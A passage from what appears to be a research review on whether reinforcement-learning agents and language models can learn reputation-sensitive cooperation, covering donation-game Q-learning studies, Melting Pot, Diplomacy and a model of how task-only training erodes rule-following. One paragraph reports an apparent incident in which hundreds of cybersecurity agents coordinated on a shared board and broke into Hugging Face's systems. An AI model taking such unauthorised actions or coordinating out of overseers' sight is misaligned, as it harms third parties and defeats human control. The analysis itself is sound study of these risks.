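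*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) trained separate agents for the different players, without shared weights, and changed each agent's player number between episodes. An agent that learned that player 3 cheats therefore could not apply that lesson to player 3 in later episodes. The paper sets rules for testing agents but leaves the training method open, so other researchers may train theirs differently. Whether agents in Melting Pot can build reputations therefore depends partly on how researchers choose to train them.

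Agents can fail to cooperate even in an environment that gives them a good reason to. In Coins, one of the two-player games, none of the agents that Agapiou and colleagues tested learned to cooperate. Baker reports that ordinary, selfish learners also failed to learn cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, even though the same two players kept meeting, remembered the last round and didn't know when the game would end. Both games test direct rather than indirect reciprocity.

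Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players each control a European power, comes closer still. Players make private agreements, then write their orders in secret and reveal them together. Everyone can see who attacked whom, and a player whose ally breaks a promise can tell the other five, whose help the betrayer may need a few turns later. *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (2026) describes Cicero, a system Meta built in 2022 that plays the game by combining a dialogue model with strategic planning. Diplomacy is now one of the text games available for training language models.

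The resemblance to village life lasts only as long as the game. Unless players meet again under the same names, someone who betrayed everybody as Austria can start the next game as Turkey with a clean reputation. Players also expect some treachery, and a well-timed betrayal may win the game. An agent could therefore learn a purely reputation-sensitive strategy, protecting its good name only until losing it no longer matters.

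### Language models in training

Much recent reinforcement learning of language models uses tasks with answers that a program can check. *RLVE* (2025) provides 400 such environments, including multiplication, sorting and finding the shortest path through a network. These environments contain no one to help or cheat. An arithmetic exercise has little need for a reputation system, but an agent that learns only from such exercises gets no practice in maintaining a good reputation.

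Some developers train language models against other players. *SPIRAL* (2025) uses self-play in two-player zero-sum language games, including Kuhn poker (a very small version of poker), and reports that the reasoning skills learned there carry over to other tasks. Other developers also use cooperative games, but *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* points out that these earlier settings had only two players. Without a third party, a model can learn at most direct reciprocity from such a game.

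More recently, researchers have turned to hidden-role games, in which players secretly belong to rival sides and try to infer each other's side from what they say and how they vote. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) trains models both to infer hidden information about others and to influence the group's decisions. Its training method can assign rewards to particular players, roles or sides. These games have recognisable players, many observers and real penalties for losing the group's trust. But players mainly want to know which side each person is on, and a hidden enemy does best by looking trustworthy without being so. The games may therefore be better at teaching agents to manage a reputation than at giving them a reason to deserve one.

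### Ratings and human writing as substitutes

Preference training includes something that resembles approval, but no later partners. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare responses, and developers use the comparisons to train a reward model to predict which ones people will prefer. Training then adjusts the language model so that its responses score higher, while keeping it close to an earlier version. Some methods replace part of the human judgment with written principles and feedback from another AI.

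Unlike a reputation, a rating doesn't affect how the next rater judges the model. Suppose a model gives someone confident but false medical advice. A rater who notices will mark the response down, and the model becomes less likely to answer that way. But the next rater doesn't know about it and judges the next response on its merits. The model therefore never learns from these ratings that one lie can make people doubt ten true statements, or that a long record of honesty can lead them to forgive a mistake.

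On the other hand, the rating in preference training is itself the reward, so this training is closer to rewarding an agent directly for being well regarded than to placing it in a world where a bad reputation leads to some other loss. This is similar to the drive Byrnes calls Approval Reward. Preference training might produce a concern for approval more readily than a donation game would, but it might equally produce a habit of writing whatever raters like.

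The other substitute is the human writing that language models first learn to predict, which includes novels about disgrace, letters of apology, court reports and online reviews. To predict such text well, a model must represent how people judge one another and what they do to avoid a bad reputation. This could explain why the DeepSeek model in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* could reason fluently about its reputation.

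Anthropic argues that language models have inherited the content of human social history but not necessarily the disposition it produced. The models it tested understood in the abstract that sources have their own incentives, but did not reliably act on that knowledge unless prompted. This finding concerns whom models trust, so it is only indirect evidence about whether they care about being trusted. It is still a good reason not to assume that a model that can explain reputation fluently also cares about its own.

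Any disposition a model gets from human writing can, in theory, survive preference training. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) gives the standard formula for the result of that training. When a model chooses between two actions, training multiplies its earlier odds of choosing one over the other by a factor that depends on the difference between their reward-model scores. If one model follows a rule half the time and another follows it nine times in ten, multiplying the odds of following it by 7.4 raises those rates to 88 and 98.5 per cent. The second model then breaks the rule only about an eighth as often as the first, because of what it learned before preference training.

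### Counting environments

No count of training environments supports the word "most" in claim 2. The nearest thing to a census is *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (Luo, Luo and colleagues, 2026), which evaluated 2,183 papers and selected more than 200 environments for closer study. It classifies environments along seven dimensions, such as the number of agents, the kind of reward and how much of the environment an agent can see. None of the seven covers whether agents can recognise one another, remember what others did or pass that information on.

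Their lists of representative environments contain 35 single-agent entries and 37 multi-agent ones, so counting entries would not show that most agents train alone. But several of the multi-agent entries are contests between two sides, or teams of robots with a common goal, and the lists leave out Melting Pot. The result also depends on what is counted. If every environment counted equally, the arithmetic and sorting tasks in *RLVE* would outnumber the games in Melting Pot by about eight to one, even if no developer used the *RLVE* tasks.

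A useful census would count how much training takes place in each environment, perhaps by the number of updates to a model or the computing power they use. For each environment, it would have to record:

- whether the agents could gain by cooperating, and could also gain by refusing to;
- whether others can recognise an agent or see some mark of what it did;
- whether news of its conduct reaches third parties who might later help it;
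- how many steps pass before the consequences arrive, compared with the discount factor and the length of the episode.

Leading AI companies would have to supply much of this information, since they don't generally publish the full mixture of environments they use. Counting how often agents cooperate would not replace it. Geng and colleagues found that learners can settle into frequent cooperation in a one-shot donation game, where helping always leaves the helper worse off, if they start with optimistic expectations and explore too little. When helping gives the recipient 5 points and takes 1 from the helper (b = 5, c = 1), this can happen whenever learners choose at random less than about 55 per cent of the time.

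Claim 2 is a reasonable guess, because many of the environments above have no third parties or no other agents at all. But Diplomacy and Melting Pot refute Geng and colleagues' stronger statement that artificial systems lack the interaction patterns behind reciprocity.

### What a task-only environment favours

Even if claim 2 is right, a further argument is needed to show that the missing pressure leads to missing traits. Brennan and colleagues give a formal one. They imagine a lineage made up of many copies of an agent. Each copy must choose between completing a task and following a rule of conduct that conflicts with it. For example, an assistant might have to decide whether to send a document that its user urgently wants sent but that the recipient may have no right to see.

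In each generation, the environment rewards one of the two choices, the same one for every copy. Copies that made that choice leave a fixed number of successors, and the rest leave none. Suppose the environment rewards the task in 80 per cent of generations and conduct in 20 per cent. A copy that always chooses the task succeeds 80 per cent of the time, which is the best any single copy can do. But if all the copies do this, the lineage dies out the first time the environment rewards conduct, which happens after five generations on average.

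The lineage grows fastest in the long run if 80 per cent of its copies choose the task and 20 per cent choose conduct. A copy then succeeds in 68 per cent of cases (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68). To see why the lineage still does better, suppose that every successful copy leaves two successors, and that the task is rewarded in eight of ten generations and conduct in the other two.

| Copies choosing the task | Average success rate of a copy | Size after ten generations, starting from 100 |
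|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | 0 |
| 90% | 74% | 441 |
| 80% | 68% | 687 |
| 70% | 62% | 531 |
| 50% | 50% | 100 |

In what Brennan and colleagues call a sandbox, an automatic scorer checks only whether the task was completed, so any copy in these lineages that chooses conduct leaves no descendants. After ten generations, a lineage that always chooses the task has grown from 100 copies to 102,400, while the 80/20 lineage has only about 11,000. Brennan and colleagues prove that the sandbox favours the task-only policy over every other, whatever objectives the agents started with, because selection depends only on what the agents do.

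This last result is close to a truism, since selection favours whatever it rewards, but it shows that an agent's success in a sandbox is no evidence of good conduct elsewhere. The policy that grows fastest in the sandbox dies out when conduct starts to affect success. The model leaves out reputation, as nobody recognises a copy or hears what it did last time. In the village, reputation is one way the environment comes to reward conduct, but a law or an attentive employer could have the same effect.

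Brennan and colleagues apply the argument to an incident at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. About 1,200 agents were working on cybersecurity tasks whose only measure of success was capturing a "flag" from a target program. For 30 to 40 per cent of the targets, the intended route to the flag was closed. The agents set up a shared message board, and about 700 of them took part in breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. This is what one would expect of agents shaped by a task-only environment. However, an investigation also found agents that refused, held back or helped others for no benefit to themselves. Brennan and colleagues acknowledge that the incident does not show how the agents acquired their behaviour.

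### How later training erodes conduct

An agent may also learn good conduct before it enters the sandbox, much as language models learn from human writing before they train on checkable tasks. Brennan and colleagues model this with a learner that counts, for each situation, how often the environment has rewarded the task and how often it has rewarded conduct, then divides its copies between the two accordingly.

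Suppose people have rewarded a learner h times for its conduct in some situation and never for the task, and a sandbox then rewards it n times for the task in the same situation. If the learner started with no leaning either way, the share of its copies that break the rule is (1 + n)/(2 + h + n). When h is 100, that share is about 1 per cent before the sandbox gives any rewards, 11 per cent after 12 rewards for the task, and half after 100.

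| Earlier rewards for conduct | Task rewards until half the copies break the rule | Task rewards until a first violation is more likely than not |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 4 |
| 100 | 100 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 37 |

The last column assumes somebody checks one random copy each time. A hundred times as much good training protects the agent's general disposition a hundred times as long, but delays the first violation less than tenfold, because the risk grows with each exposure and the small risks add up long before any single one is large. If somebody checks 100 copies at a time, the wait in the bottom row falls from 37 exposures to about 4.

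A learner that forgets does worse. If each new reward moves its behaviour a tenth of the way towards the rewarded action, seven rewards for the task will make half its copies break the rule, no matter how long they had followed it. Later experience with people can also undo what the sandbox taught. For the counting learner, that takes about as many exposures as it had in the sandbox.

Small neural networks behaved similarly. Brennan and colleagues first trained them for about 139 exposures per situation in an environment with human-like rewards, then moved them to a sandbox. One kind of network learned to predict which action the environment would reward. When it kept training on its whole history, it broke strict rules only 12 per cent of the time after 21 sandbox exposures per situation. Without that training, it broke them more than 97 per cent of the time after fewer than four exposures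 per situation.

Another kind of network learned to repeat its own rewarded actions, which is closer to how reinforcement learning usually works. It never broke the rules if it had practised on its history, but without that practice it always broke them after about ten exposures. When the task became twice as valuable as any in training, even the network that had practised on its history broke the rules 69 per cent of the time.

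### Limits of the model

The 80/20 result depends on all copies sharing the same luck and on severe punishment. If each copy's reward were independent of the others', always choosing the task would be best for the lineage as well as for the copy. The same policy is also best if copies that break a rule keep a fifth or more of their successors. An environment can therefore reward good conduct 20 per cent of the time and still favour agents that ignore it.

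Reinforcement learning also does not usually copy and discard whole agents. It mostly raises the expected reward of each attempt, so an ordinary learner facing the 80/20 environment would drift towards always choosing the task. The networks that learned to repeat their own rewarded actions did this, settling on whichever action was rewarded more often in each situation. The lineage's 20 per cent of well-behaved copies is therefore a poor prediction for most current training, but there is more reason to worry about agents that treat conduct as an occasional nuisance.

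The erosion results may be too pessimistic for another reason. The counting learner keeps a separate tally for every situation, so practising multiplication would not affect whether it sends a confidential document, and only a sandbox that rewards sending the document would. Real networks generalise between situations, so a model that learns to cheat on coding tests may behave worse elsewhere, but how much worse is an empirical question. Keeping a language model close to an earlier, better-behaved version may also slow the erosion. Brennan and colleagues expect this and propose testing it on a language model, but their own experiments used only small networks with two numerical inputs.

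Their agents also can only choose between completing the task and following the rule. They can't ask the user whether the recipient is allowed to see the document, and they can't influence how anyone judges them. A villager with a doubtful reputation would probably check what was allowed and try to influence what others thought.

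## Learning agents given a ready-made reputation system

Many training environments lack something that reputation needs, but a designer can supply it by giving every agent a public record and fixing the assessment rule in advance. Several research groups have tried this with simple learners in the donation game. Some populations learned to cooperate, but others ignored the records and refused to help anyone, even under rules that work well in evolutionary models.

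### A table of values

Most of these experiments use Q-learning, a standard method in which the agent keeps a table with a row for each situation it can observe and a column for each action. Each entry, called a Q-value, estimates the discounted reward the agent will collect if it takes that action and then always chooses the action with the highest Q-value. In Geng and colleagues' version, two players simultaneously decide whether to help each other. Each player observes its own reputation and its partner's, both of which are either good or bad, so its table has four rows and eight entries.

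The agent usually takes the action with the higher value. Now and then it explores, which means choosing at random, so that it keeps learning about the other action too. After each encounter, or each batch of encounters, it corrects the entries it has used:

new value = old value + learning rate × (reward + γ × best value in the next situation − old value)

Suppose every entry starts at 0, the learning rate is 0.1, b is 5, c is 1 and the partner helps. If the agent refuses, its reward is 5 and the entry for refusing rises to 0.5. If it helps, its reward is 4 and the entry for helping rises to only 0.4. So the agent first learns to refuse.

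Reputation can change this only through the term for the next situation. An agent that refuses a good partner may start its next encounter with a bad reputation. If partners then treat it worse, the values in its bad-reputation rows gradually fall below those in its good-reputation rows, and the entry for refusing then starts to fall too. The agent must therefore learn that a bad reputation leads to worse treatment before it can learn to avoid one, and until then it and all the other learners keep refusing people.

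### When helping is stable

Geng and colleagues worked out which policies would last if the agents reached them. They call a policy stable if, when everyone follows it, the prescribed action has a strictly higher value than the alternative in every situation. Learning then corrects small errors in the tables.

Their condition for image scoring, γq > c/b, comes from comparing two choices. An agent with a good reputation meets a partner who also has one, in a population that helps everyone except partners known to be bad.

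1. If it helps, it pays c and keeps its good name.
2. If it refuses, it saves c and gets a bad name. The next partner knows this with probability q and then withholds b. The loss comes one step later, so it counts as γqb.
3. The agent can restore its good name by helping in that next encounter, so nothing after that differs.
4. Helping is therefore better if γqb is greater than c, or γq > c/b.

The table shows how much better or worse helping is than refusing when b is 5 and c is 1.

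| Discount factor γ | Share of reputations known, q | Advantage of helping |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | −1.00 |
| 0.1 | 100% | −0.50 |
| 0.5 | 50% | +0.25 |
| 0.99 | 10% | −0.51 |
| 0.99 | 50% | +1.48 |
| 0.99 | 100% | +3.95 |

When γ is 0, the update ignores the next situation altogether, so no reputation system can make such a learner cooperate.

Geng and colleagues' result for image scoring depends on restricting the agents, which always refuse partners they know to be bad and learn only how to treat everyone else. If the agents could help bad partners, Leimar and Hammerstein's objection to image scoring would apply to them as it does to evolving populations.

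The leading eight rules don't need the restriction, because a good agent can refuse to help a bad partner without losing its good reputation. Geng and colleagues prove that if every agent knows every reputation and explores very little, all eight rules are stable when γ > c/b, where c/b is 0.2 here. Their agents share one public record, so they can't have the private disagreements that ruined stern judging in Hilbe and colleagues' model.

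They also ran simulations with 100 learners, γ = 0.999, q = 0.9 and the same b and c, again under image scoring with the restriction. The learners started with tables that favoured refusal in every situation, but they learned to help partners with good reputations. In further simulations, learners that began by refusing everyone reached each of the leading eight.

That outcome was far from guaranteed, because refusing everybody is stable for learners too, whatever their discount factor. Cooperation can last when γ > c/b, but learners won't necessarily find it.

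### Ten learners who mostly refused

Anastassacos, García and colleagues (2021), in *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning*, gave ten Q-learners seemingly favourable conditions. A central authority applied stern judging, which approves of helping good partners and refusing bad ones, and assigned the wrong reputation only one time in a thousand. The learners had a discount factor of 0.99 and played 10,000 episodes of 200 random encounters each. The researchers repeated the experiment 20 times for each setting.

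With b/c = 5, the learners barely cooperated, doing about as badly as learners under a rule that labels everyone bad whatever they do. With b/c = 10, cooperation reached about 40 per cent. Evolutionary models of a population this size, in which players copy whoever is doing well, predict 70 to 75 per cent cooperation at b/c = 5.

Anastassacos and colleagues explain the gap by saying that reputation turns the prisoner's dilemma into something closer to a stag hunt. In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only if both go after it, and either can catch a hare alone. Each should hunt the stag if the other will, and a hare otherwise. Hunting the stag together and each hunting a hare are both equilibria, so the hunters have to coordinate. Similarly, in the donation game with reputations, helping people with good reputations is worthwhile if enough others do it, and otherwise it is best to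 help nobody.

We can estimate how many are enough by extending Geng and colleagues' condition. Suppose a share x of an agent's partners respond to reputations and the rest refuse everyone. A good reputation is then worth γqxb, so helping is the better choice only when γqx > c/b. Without discounting, this threshold is the same as Nowak and Sigmund's minimum share of discriminators, c/(bq). With γ = 0.99 and q = 1, the threshold for x is just over 20 per cent when b/c = 5 and about 10 per cent when b/c = 10, which may be why the learners did better at the higher ratio.

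At the start of training, hardly any agents respond consistently to reputations. The learners are still changing their behavior, so early experience doesn't reliably predict how partners will behave later. Each learner also estimates the value of its actions as if the other agents' behavior were fixed. Under those conditions, refusal appears to be the best choice, and it actually becomes the best choice as more agents adopt it.

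Limits on what the agents could observe may have made things worse. Anastassacos and colleagues describe the rows of the table as the opponent's reputation, although the 16 policies they classify can also depend on the agent's own. If the agent's own reputation was missing, the update treated having a good name and having a bad name as the same situation. The next opponent is equally likely to have a good reputation whether the agent has just helped or refused, so the term for the next situation would cancel out and refusing would look better by 1 at any discount factor. This can't be the whole explanation, since similar learners did cooperate once the researchers changed the population. But it fits a general point in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026), that how situations are defined strongly affects what Q-learners achieve.

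### Fixed reciprocators

The first remedy was to add fixed reciprocators, which never learn and always help agents with a good reputation and refuse all others. The researchers kept the population at ten agents, set b/c at 5 and varied the number of reciprocators. Cooperation jumped when reciprocators made up 20 per cent of the population.

The estimate above predicts a jump at about that point. Each learner has nine possible partners. If one is a reciprocator and the rest refuse everyone, a good name is worth 0.99 × 1/9 × 5 = 0.55 in the next encounter, less than the 1 a learner gives up by helping. With two reciprocators it is worth 1.10, so helping benefits even the first learner to try it, and each learner that joins in makes a good name more valuable to the others. Anastassacos and colleagues report that the proportion of reciprocators needed stays about the same in populations of other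 sizes, as expected if the jump depends on the chance of meeting one.

The learners adopted the same policy as the reciprocators. They did not help everyone, because stern judging gives a bad reputation to anyone who helps a partner with a bad reputation.

Learning agents can also learn to cooperate with human reciprocators. *Cooperation Through Indirect Reciprocity in Child-Robot Interactions* (2025) found that indirect reciprocity extends to children playing with robots, and that the children's strategies gave learning algorithms enough information to learn to cooperate. The algorithms were multi-armed bandits, which are even simpler than Q-learning because they only estimate the reward from each action. However, the children and robots faced coordination problems, which give players less temptation to defect than a donation game does.

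These experiments don't show that the learners came to care about reputation. The rewards were ordinary game payoffs, and helping spread once it increased an agent's payoff, as one would expect of a strategy that responds to reputation. Making the encounters secret afterwards would be a poor test, because the agents' tables have no row for being unobserved, so an agent that had stopped learning would behave as before.

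### Imaginary partners

The second remedy was an intrinsic reward that the researchers call introspection. After each encounter, the agent's reward combines what it earned with what it would have earned by playing against itself. With b = 5 and c = 1, an agent that would help a copy of itself scores 4 in the imaginary encounter, and one that would refuse scores 0.

The paper is inconsistent about α, which sets the mix of real and imaginary payoffs in an agent's reward. In the printed formula, α is the weight on the real payoff, so α = 1 should reproduce the ordinary learners that barely cooperated. But the text calls α = 1 the maximum level of introspection and reports cooperation near 50 per cent there, which makes sense only if α is the weight on the imaginary payoff. The paper gives both 0.8 and 0.6 as the best α, so on this reading the agents cooperated most when the imaginary payoff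 had more than half the weight in their reward.

Even then, cooperation reached only 75 per cent. The agents used policies that depended on reputation almost 90 per cent of the time, but they disagreed about which reputation to reward. The computer stores reputations as 1 and 0, and the agents aren't told that 1 means "good", so some learned to help agents marked 1 and refuse those marked 0, while others learned the reverse.

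Stern judging is prone to this confusion because swapping "good" and "bad" throughout its definition gives the same rule. In either version, helping a bad partner or refusing a good one makes you bad. A population that always helped 0s and refused 1s would therefore work perfectly well, with everyone holding a reputation of 0. Simple standing lacks this symmetry because helping anyone counts as good. Introspection makes agents more willing to help but doesn't settle which label means "good". The fixed reciprocators settle this by all helping the 1s. With both remedies, 5 per cent reciprocators and an α of 0.6 were enough for at least 90 per cent cooperation.

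The two remedies have different implications for claim 4, which holds that adding reputational pressure would produce the traits. Adding reciprocators changes the society but not the learner's reward. Introspection changes what the learner is rewarded for, so any cooperation it produces is partly due to the designers. Rewarding the agent for being well regarded would be closer to the human case, but introspection doesn't do that.

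### When learners also judge

In all of these experiments, a central authority decided which agents were good. Anastassacos and colleagues then replaced it with a randomly chosen third agent, which judged both players after each encounter. The agents had to learn how to judge as well as how to act, and they received no direct reward for judging well.

On their own, the agents learned to refuse everyone. Once everyone refuses, reputations carry no useful information, so the agents have little to learn from and no reason to judge carefully. Making half the population fixed reciprocators produced only 30 per cent cooperation among the learners. Introspection alone did better, but not reliably. Combining the two, with half the agents fixed and α at 0.6, raised cooperation to 80 per cent.

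These agents settled on image scoring about three-quarters of the time. The paper treats this as a stable outcome, but the usual objection to image scoring should still apply. The fixed reciprocators, which made up half the population, may have kept it stable, because they go on refusing to help cheats even when they lose by it.

### Majorities and minorities

Real reputation systems also have to deal with people who treat outsiders differently. *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity* (Smit and Santos, 2024) divided the population into a majority of 90 per cent and a minority of 10 per cent. Agents could take a partner's group into account, and the assessment rule could judge help within a group and help between groups by different standards. Smit and Santos measured fairness as the average payoff of the worse-off group divided by that of the better-off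 group.

They first checked all 65,536 combinations of an assessment rule and a strategy for each group to find which were evolutionarily stable. The majority can cooperate among themselves while the minority refuses everyone, but if the majority refuses everyone, the minority can't sustain cooperation even among its own members.

The threshold estimated earlier helps explain this asymmetry. A minority member meets another minority member only about one time in ten. If only the minority responds to reputations, a good reputation brings her about 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, less than the 1 she gives up by helping. If only the majority responds, a majority member can expect 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. Minority members are no less willing to cooperate, but they meet each other too rarely for helping to be worthwhile.

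An even-handed assessment rule did not guarantee much cooperation, and some biased rules still allowed high cooperation and fairness. The rules that did best on both measures used either stern judging or simple standing for each of the two kinds of encounter, though not necessarily the same one for both.

Smit and Santos then replaced the theoretical players with 50 Q-learners, 45 in the majority and 5 in the minority. These learners have no discount factor. When an agent receives a donation, or fails to receive one, the algorithm credits the result to the agent's last action as a donor. This makes it much easier to learn from the link that reputation creates between the two events. The action gets full credit for the next benefit, but none for anything that arrives after the agent's next turn as donor.

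Even with that assistance and b/c = 10, some rules that were stable in theory failed to produce fair cooperation in practice. Stern judging and close variants lost very little. A mixed rule, with stern judging inside groups and simple standing between them, led to one of three different patterns of behaviour, each in roughly a third of the 50 runs. The rule and settings were the same in every run, so the differences came only from chance events during learning.

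At lower values of b/c, the outcome under stern judging depended heavily on the learners' initial tables. The learners were more likely to cooperate if the researchers had set up enough of them to help good partners from the start.

### Stable and reachable outcomes

The studies appear to disagree partly because Geng and colleagues ask whether cooperation would last, whereas Anastassacos and colleagues ask whether a particular kind of learner would reach it. They can both be right, since cooperation can be stable once established even if those learners have no way of reaching it. But Geng and colleagues' simulated learners did reach cooperation, from a worse starting point, so the details of the learning must matter as well.

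| | Anastassacos and colleagues | Smit and Santos | Geng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learners | 10 | 50, in two groups | 100 |
| Rows of the table | Described as the partner's reputation | Partner's reputation and whether it is in the same group | Both players' reputations |
| Updates | From a memory of the latest episode | After every encounter | From batches of 64 encounters |
| Exploration | 10% throughout | 10% throughout | Falls from 100% to 1% |
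| Result | Little cooperation at b/c = 5 under stern judging | High cooperation at b/c = 10 under stern judging; depends on the start at lower ratios | Cooperation at b/c = 5 under image scoring, with refusal of bad partners built in |

These studies differ in too many ways for the table to show which difference was decisive. *Reputation As a New Route to Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chiva Gil, 2026) reports a more direct comparison from a doctoral project. The agents observe both reputations, which a central system assigns. Populations of 500 Q-learners came to cooperate under stern judging and simple standing, but collapsed into mutual refusal under image scoring and shunning. Image scoring presumably failed here because the agents were free to help bad partners.

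In Chiva Gil's populations, learners that responded to reputations competed at first with learners that refused to cooperate with anyone. Once enough learners responded to reputations, the whole population quickly moved to cooperation. This tipping point was lower under stern judging than under simple standing.

He also compared several versions of the learning algorithm under stern judging. The population reached the tipping point more often when updates were noisier, and when they corrected an entry more strongly the more often the agent used it. The second kind of update may help because an agent that almost always refuses soon learns how little refusing earns when everyone does it, while its estimate for helping, which it rarely tries, stays higher for longer. Chiva Gil concludes that earlier work, including Anastassacos's and Smit's studies, was too pessimistic about reputation.

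His results also count against the broader conclusion that reputation alone is not a strong factor in the emergence of cooperation. In *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023) cite the ten-learner experiment as evidence for that conclusion, and they combine reputation with punishment and a choice of partners. Those additions may well be useful, but some learners come to cooperate without them.

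Noise can help agents escape mutual refusal. An agent stuck there has accurate information and acts on it sensibly, so it needs a run of luck that makes helping look better than it is. Enough other agents need similar luck at about the same time. Averaging over a large batch of encounters removes this luck. Geng and colleagues demonstrated this in a stag hunt that paid each player 4 if both cooperated and 1 if both refused. If only one refused, that player got 2 and the other got 0. Learners that started out refusing began to cooperate sooner when their batches were smaller.

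According to their formula for the stag hunt, the rate of escape from mutual refusal falls exponentially as batch size grows. Doubling the batch size squares the main factor in that rate, so a factor of 1 in 100 becomes 1 in 10,000. The exponent for leaving cooperation is 64 times larger, so learners that start cooperating should hardly ever stop. They attribute the learners' escape in their reputation game to the same kind of noise, but they varied batch size directly only in the stag hunt.

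Agents also need some exploration to discover that helping has begun to bring higher rewards, but if they explore constantly, they treat other agents at random, which weakens the link between having a good reputation and receiving help. Starting with a high exploration rate and gradually lowering it, as Geng and colleagues did, is a reasonable compromise, although their experiments don't isolate its effect.

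The starting point also matters in other settings. In *Emergence of cooperation* (2026), either a cooperative or an uncooperative outcome can persist among Q-learners under the same payoffs. The simulations start from all four combinations of high or low reputation and high or low cooperation. Cooperation spreads outwards from small clusters as learning at their edges leads neighbours to cooperate.

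More powerful learners can run into the same problems. Lin and colleagues placed a single learner among partners that already followed stern judging or simple standing, so it did not have to wait for a tipping point. It could give any amount from nothing to a full donation. They tested DDPG and TD3, two deep-learning algorithms designed for continuous control tasks such as moving a robot's joints. Whenever the best policy required treating partners differently, both algorithms settled on treating everyone the same, because they could not learn which of their actions had earned a good reputation.

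## Learning agents that must form reputations themselves

In the experiments so far, a designer kept the agents' records and usually decided what counted as good behaviour. A harder test is to leave both jobs to the agents, so that each must learn whom to help while the others are still learning how to judge it. The ten Q-learners ended up refusing to help anyone when they had to judge one another without extra help, but four other methods have done better.

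### Random shares in other agents' payoffs

Baker, at OpenAI, trained neural networks on a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating takes 2 from a player and gives the partner 4, so b/c is 2. At the start of each training episode, the environment randomly sorted the agents into groups and set how much each group member's payoff counted towards the others' rewards. These weights formed a reward matrix, with one row per agent. In this made-up example, Anna and Ben share a group and Carla is alone.

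| | Anna's payoff | Ben's payoff | Carla's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna's reward | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Ben's reward | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Carla's reward | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If Anna cooperates with Ben, her payoff falls by 2 and his rises by 4. Her reward changes by −2 × 0.75 + 4 × 0.25 = −0.5, so in a single round she would rather defect. If Ben cooperates with Anna, his reward changes by −2 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.4 = +0.4, so he gains immediately. In general, cooperating increases an agent's immediate reward if more than a third of the weight in its row is on its partner. Under the rules Baker used to draw the weights, an agent in the two-player game meets this condition in three out of eight episodes.

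The agents do not see the matrix itself. Each gets its own copy with random noise added to every entry, and it knows how noisy each entry is. Anna might read her 0.25 as 0.7 and know that the reading is unreliable, while Ben's copy happens to be accurate. She can't tell from her copy whether Ben is a friend, but she can watch what he does. Baker expected this kind of uncertainty to teach agents to respond to one another's behaviour. Once they do, cooperating can benefit even an agent with no share in anyone else's payoff. (Delton and colleagues' simulated agents also became more generous through uncertainty, but theirs was about whether they would meet again.)

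Baker tested the agents without the shares or the noise, so each agent's reward was its own payoff and the agent knew it. Unlike his selfish learners, agents trained with uncertain shares still cooperated with each other. They also defected more against a program that always defected than against one that always cooperated.

This worked only when the agents had different information. When Baker gave them all the same noisy copy of the matrix, they went back to defecting. They did cooperate when their copies differed but were equally reliable, though they often kept cooperating with a program that never cooperated.

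### Two tests of reputation

The behavior described so far is direct reciprocity. To see whether the agents would form reputations, Baker trained them in groups of three. At each step two of them played while all three watched, and episodes lasted 20 steps on average. Each agent had an identity code of 16 random numbers, which changed at the start of each episode. The agents' networks could carry information from one step to the next, but there was no other record of conduct, so if an agent had a reputation, it existed only in the others' memories.

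In the Hold Out test, Baker replaced one agent with a program that either always cooperated or always defected. The agent being tested sat out and watched until the last step, when it played the program for the first time. Agents trained with uncertain shares usually treated the program as it had treated others. Agents trained selfishly or with exact information about their shares never learned to do this. The agents had no information that this step was the last, so those that cooperated may have done so to get help later.

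The Prior Rapport test is harder. The tested agent first plays a few rounds with a second trained agent, then watches that agent play a constant defector, and finally plays both. It should cooperate with the second agent and defect against the defector. But the second agent has probably just defected against the defector, and the tested agent must not penalize it for that, which is the same problem that image scoring fails to solve.

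The agents managed this only partly. In the best runs, they cooperated with the acquaintance up to 60 per cent more than with the defector, but only if they had often trained against earlier versions of themselves. Baker later allowed negative weights, so that one agent could gain from another's loss, and reputations then emerged much more reliably. It makes sense that agents pay more attention to what others have done when some of those others are enemies.

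Agents given the same training also learned to form alliances. In a simulated world with three agents but only enough food for two, two of them often joined forces to keep the third away from it. In some runs, one agent suffered up to 90 per cent of the deaths in an episode. An agent can evidently learn to be a dependable partner without learning to treat outsiders well.

### Making reward depend on reputation

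Baker's agents could have an interest in others' payoffs during training, but he never rewarded them for having a good name. Ren, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, came closer to doing that. They placed 400 agents on a grid, where each plays with its four neighbours. After every round the neighbours rate the agent, and a running average of their ratings gives its reputation, P, between 0 and 1. In this method, called LR2, the agent learns from

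reward = β × payoff + (1 − β) × P × payoff

The number β is the fraction of its payoff that an agent keeps regardless of its reputation. If β is 0.6, an agent with a perfect reputation keeps all of its payoff, and an agent with the worst possible reputation keeps 60 per cent. The table shows what an agent would receive from one neighbour when b is 1.3 and c is 0.3.

| What the agent does | Its reputation | If the neighbour cooperates | If the neighbour defects |
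|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | 1 | 1.00 | −0.30 |
| Cooperates | 0 | 0.60 | −0.18 |
| Defects | 1 | 1.30 | 0 |
| Defects | 0 | 0.78 | 0 |

A defector among cooperators gets 1.30 until its neighbours notice. Once its reputation has fallen to 0, it gets 0.78, less than the 1.00 that a well-regarded cooperator gets. Accurate reputations therefore make cooperation the better choice among cooperators, though defection is still better among defectors. This turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, in which the agents still have to coordinate on mutual cooperation, the better outcome.

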